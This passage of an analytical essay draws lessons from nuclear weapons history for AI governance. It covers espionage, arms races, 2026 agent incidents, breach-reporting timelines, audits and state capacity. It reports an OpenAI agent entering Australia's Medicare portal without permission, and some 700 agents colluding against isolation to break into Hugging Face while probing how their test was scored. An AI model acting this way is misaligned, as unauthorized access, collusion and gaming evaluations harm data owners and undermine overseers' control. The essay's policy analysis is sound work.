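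The factor of ten is a forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. But even if technology advanced at only three times the old pace, it would make about 16 years' worth of progress before all the locks were in place.

### Can secrecy buy time for safety work?

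Some people have suggested that developers should make AI more powerful first and work on safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord argues that the history of atomic spying counts against this. Key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. An AI company with security as strict as Los Alamos's that leaked as quickly would have rivals close behind it and almost no time to spend on safety.

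The history of the bomb only partly supports the claim that rivals will be close behind once ideas leak. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the implosion bomb in 1945 but did not test one until 1949, because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. The Americans therefore kept a four-year lead even though their secrecy had failed.

An AI company might not keep its lead for four years, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. If spies took a model's weights instead of a description of how to train it, a rival with enough chips could start using it at once. Rivals can also learn a lot without spying. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme. An AI company gives its competitors similar proof whenever it releases a product that can do something new.

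Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, helped by large networks and recruits who sympathized with communism. He still guesses that spying will remain very effective. That seems reasonable, especially since a company selling its product to the public has more to protect and fewer ways to isolate its staff than a wartime army.

The American monopoly suggests another reason not to leave safety until late, which is that a developer may waste its lead even if spies don't shorten it. The US government had time to decide who could order an attack and to negotiate international control, but it didn't formally settle the first until September 1948 and never reached an agreement on the second. An AI company with a secure lead could do the same, because its managers would still want to sell the next product.

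### Is the rival really racing?

The United States raced against a German bomb that was nowhere near completion, and later against hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. It would have done better to check first. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 international ban. This was one reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

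Governments can look for several signs of a secret AI project. Leading researchers may stop publishing, as American physicists did in the 1940s. A large project would also need many chips, a lot of electricity and a budget that is hard to hide.

Better information would sometimes show that a race is real. The first Soviet bomb surprised the CIA, and it would have surprised any government that assumed its rivals were slow until someone proved otherwise. Even when it was known that there was no race, work continued at Los Alamos and on McNamara's missile programme. Checking whether a rival is racing would do more good if leaders decided beforehand what they would cancel if it was not.

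The rule is harder to apply to AI companies. They compete openly for customers, so it's clear that they are in a race. But outsiders can't easily see how good the companies' unreleased systems are, or whether one company would slow down if another did. Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid calling the competition as a whole an "arms race", because AI has so many civilian uses. A government could repeat the old mistake by taking a rival country's commercial boom for a secret military project.

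### Do close calls bring reform?

Two incidents in 2026 offer an early test of whether frightening events lead to better safeguards for AI. Both involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for a user entered, without permission, a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

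In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

Some action followed quickly. Eleven weeks after the July break-in, six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. Australia set up its own task force and a rapid review, and plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

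This is fast compared with the nuclear case, where SAC kept flying armed bombers on airborne alert for seven years after Goldsboro. But the order of events does not prove that the break-in caused the accord, because the companies and the White House had other reasons to want one. The Australian response is easier to connect to the breach, though Information Age writes that the incident gave the government "more fuel" for a law, which suggests the government was already considering one.

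The American measures are also the kind that nuclear organizations accepted most readily, because they cost little and do not slow the main work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding rule that delayed a product would better test whether close calls lead to reform. The modest damage so far could work against reform, since people who hear of a lucky escape often become more willing to take the same risk.

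### Who can stop a system?

By late 1948 the United States had at least decided that only the president could order a nuclear attack. With AI, the company that runs a system normally decides whether to stop it. The September accord does not change this, because it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it. The government does have older tools, such as export controls and corporate and liability law, but legislators wrote them for other purposes, and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

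A company can in principle turn off its own agents faster than any government could order it to, much as SAC ended its airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. But it has to know that something is wrong, and OpenAI seems to have learned of the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, weeks after the agent had finished.

### Who hears about an accident, and when?

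Documents the Australian government released in November 2026 show how slowly news of the Medicare breach travelled. The dates come from Information Age and are in Australian time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
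| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Most of the delay was OpenAI's. For up to 54 days the company apparently did not know what its agent had done, and it then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The government added nine more days, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

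Nuclear organizations also had trouble sharing information about accidents. The armed services, for example, had no regular way to report them to Sandia. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross their borders. No such treaty covers AI, although an AI agent can reach computers in other countries far more easily than fallout can spread there.

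### Who checks the safety claims?

OpenAI let outsiders examine the July break-in. Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. By contrast, the public waited sixty years for a reasonably full version of Sandia's report on Goldsboro.

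The outside investigators also improved on OpenAI's explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored. Locking up the answers would not remove that motive.

But OpenAI chose whether to let the investigators in, and it could remove information from what they published. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in its report. We have to trust METR on this, and it had only six days. American air-crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence without an airline's invitation.

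Under the accord, outside checks are supposed to become routine. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

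A company could meet the December deadline without anyone having examined a single system. SAC met a similar requirement by installing locks on its Minuteman missiles, but it gave the launch crews the code. An auditor whom the company hires and pays may also hesitate to criticize it. In a work Hatz reviews, Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors check management and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the most dangerous abilities itself.

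Even a fully independent auditor would struggle to show that an AI system is safe. A. R. Wasil and colleagues, whom Hatz's review also covers, want developers to prove that certain risks stay below a set limit, as operators of nuclear power stations must. Sandia could never show from experience that its older bombs met the one-in-a-million standard, because there had been too few accidents. AI developers have the advantage that they can run a test millions of times at little cost, but the tests have to resemble real use, and the developers have to know which failures are independent. For example, a risk estimate made before July 2026 that treated 700 agents as separate would have missed the danger of them working together.

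### Preparing for an emergency

The Medicare breach suggests some inexpensive preparations. A law could have required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of discovering the breach, through a contact point that was staffed around the clock and could reach the prime minister's office the same day. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the government would then have heard about it after 57 days instead of 92. Only better monitoring of agents while they work could have removed the 54 days before discovery.

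Other proposals concern what happens before and after an incident. Ortega, whose work Hatz includes, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that nobody has to argue about it during a crisis. METR has asked companies to keep a systematic log of misbehaviour by their agents and to investigate the worst cases in depth, to find out what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them. The Decoder reports that METR would like independent researchers to conduct these investigations or at least review them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes regular channels between governments, AI developers and military operators, because each group knows things the others need. Participants at its meeting found that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, while developers know little about how nuclear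 forces operate.

Reporting rules can backfire if they cover too much, because officials will stop reading the reports. NORAD held more than 3,700 routine conference calls in eighteen months, and officers could easily pick out the few serious incidents only because there were separate, more urgent levels of call for them. A report can also reveal a weakness to criminals before anyone has fixed it, so the people who can fix it should be told first and the public later.

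Penalties are harder to design. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records. If the law punished a company for every day since the breach, a company might prefer not to search. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the problem avoids this, but it rewards companies that don't look, so governments would also need to require some monitoring.

### Building state capacity early

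Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how strictly to do so. They want governments to start now because agencies take years to build, and they recommend six kinds of measures:

- reporting rules that teach officials how to collect and protect information about advanced AI
- safe ways for employees to warn the government about dangers
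- secure sharing of information with allies
- legal definitions that officials can update quickly
- the capacity to test models before release
- security standards that protect model weights from theft

Like Wiesner's plan for a lock in every future weapon, this fits Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that people can reverse.

Winter and Bullock argue that competition pushes companies to hurry, and that much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. They accept part of the objection, made by people who trust the market, that companies already have good reasons to avoid a disaster because it would ruin their reputations and invite harsh regulation. SAC had even stronger reasons to prevent an accidental explosion, but it still resisted locks that might delay a launch.

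People who favour precaution make the opposite objection, that building capacity is too weak a response to a possible catastrophe. Winter and Bullock reply that strict early rules could drive development to countries with less oversight, and that nobody yet knows exactly what to restrict. Their reply is weaker if AI advances as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, because even a well-staffed, well-informed agency may need a year to win the legal power to act.

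Some of their claims are too strong. They write that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies, but the measures include mandatory testing, which could delay a product. They also argue that if AI might transform society, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. That is true only of measures that do improve the odds, and a well-meant programme such as Atoms for Peace can worsen them.

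Flexible powers are risky because people can stretch them. Eisenhower feared his commanders might do this with their advance permission to use nuclear weapons. An official who can redefine which AI systems the law covers could use that power against a company the government dislikes. Legislators could limit the danger by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks and letting a court review them, although this would make the powers slower to use.

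Besides preparing regulators, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build AI tools that help officials make decisions, remove rules that keep those officials from using AI, and start designing institutions for new problems such as the rights of digital beings. They also want many countries and organizations to have access to the most advanced AI, so that no small group can use it to seize power. This conflicts with proposals to stop dangerous AI from spreading. With nuclear weapons, governments mostly chose to limit the spread and accepted that a few countries would hold far more power than others. AI policymakers face the same choice, but are less certain whether the spread of dangerous AI or the concentration of power is the greater danger.
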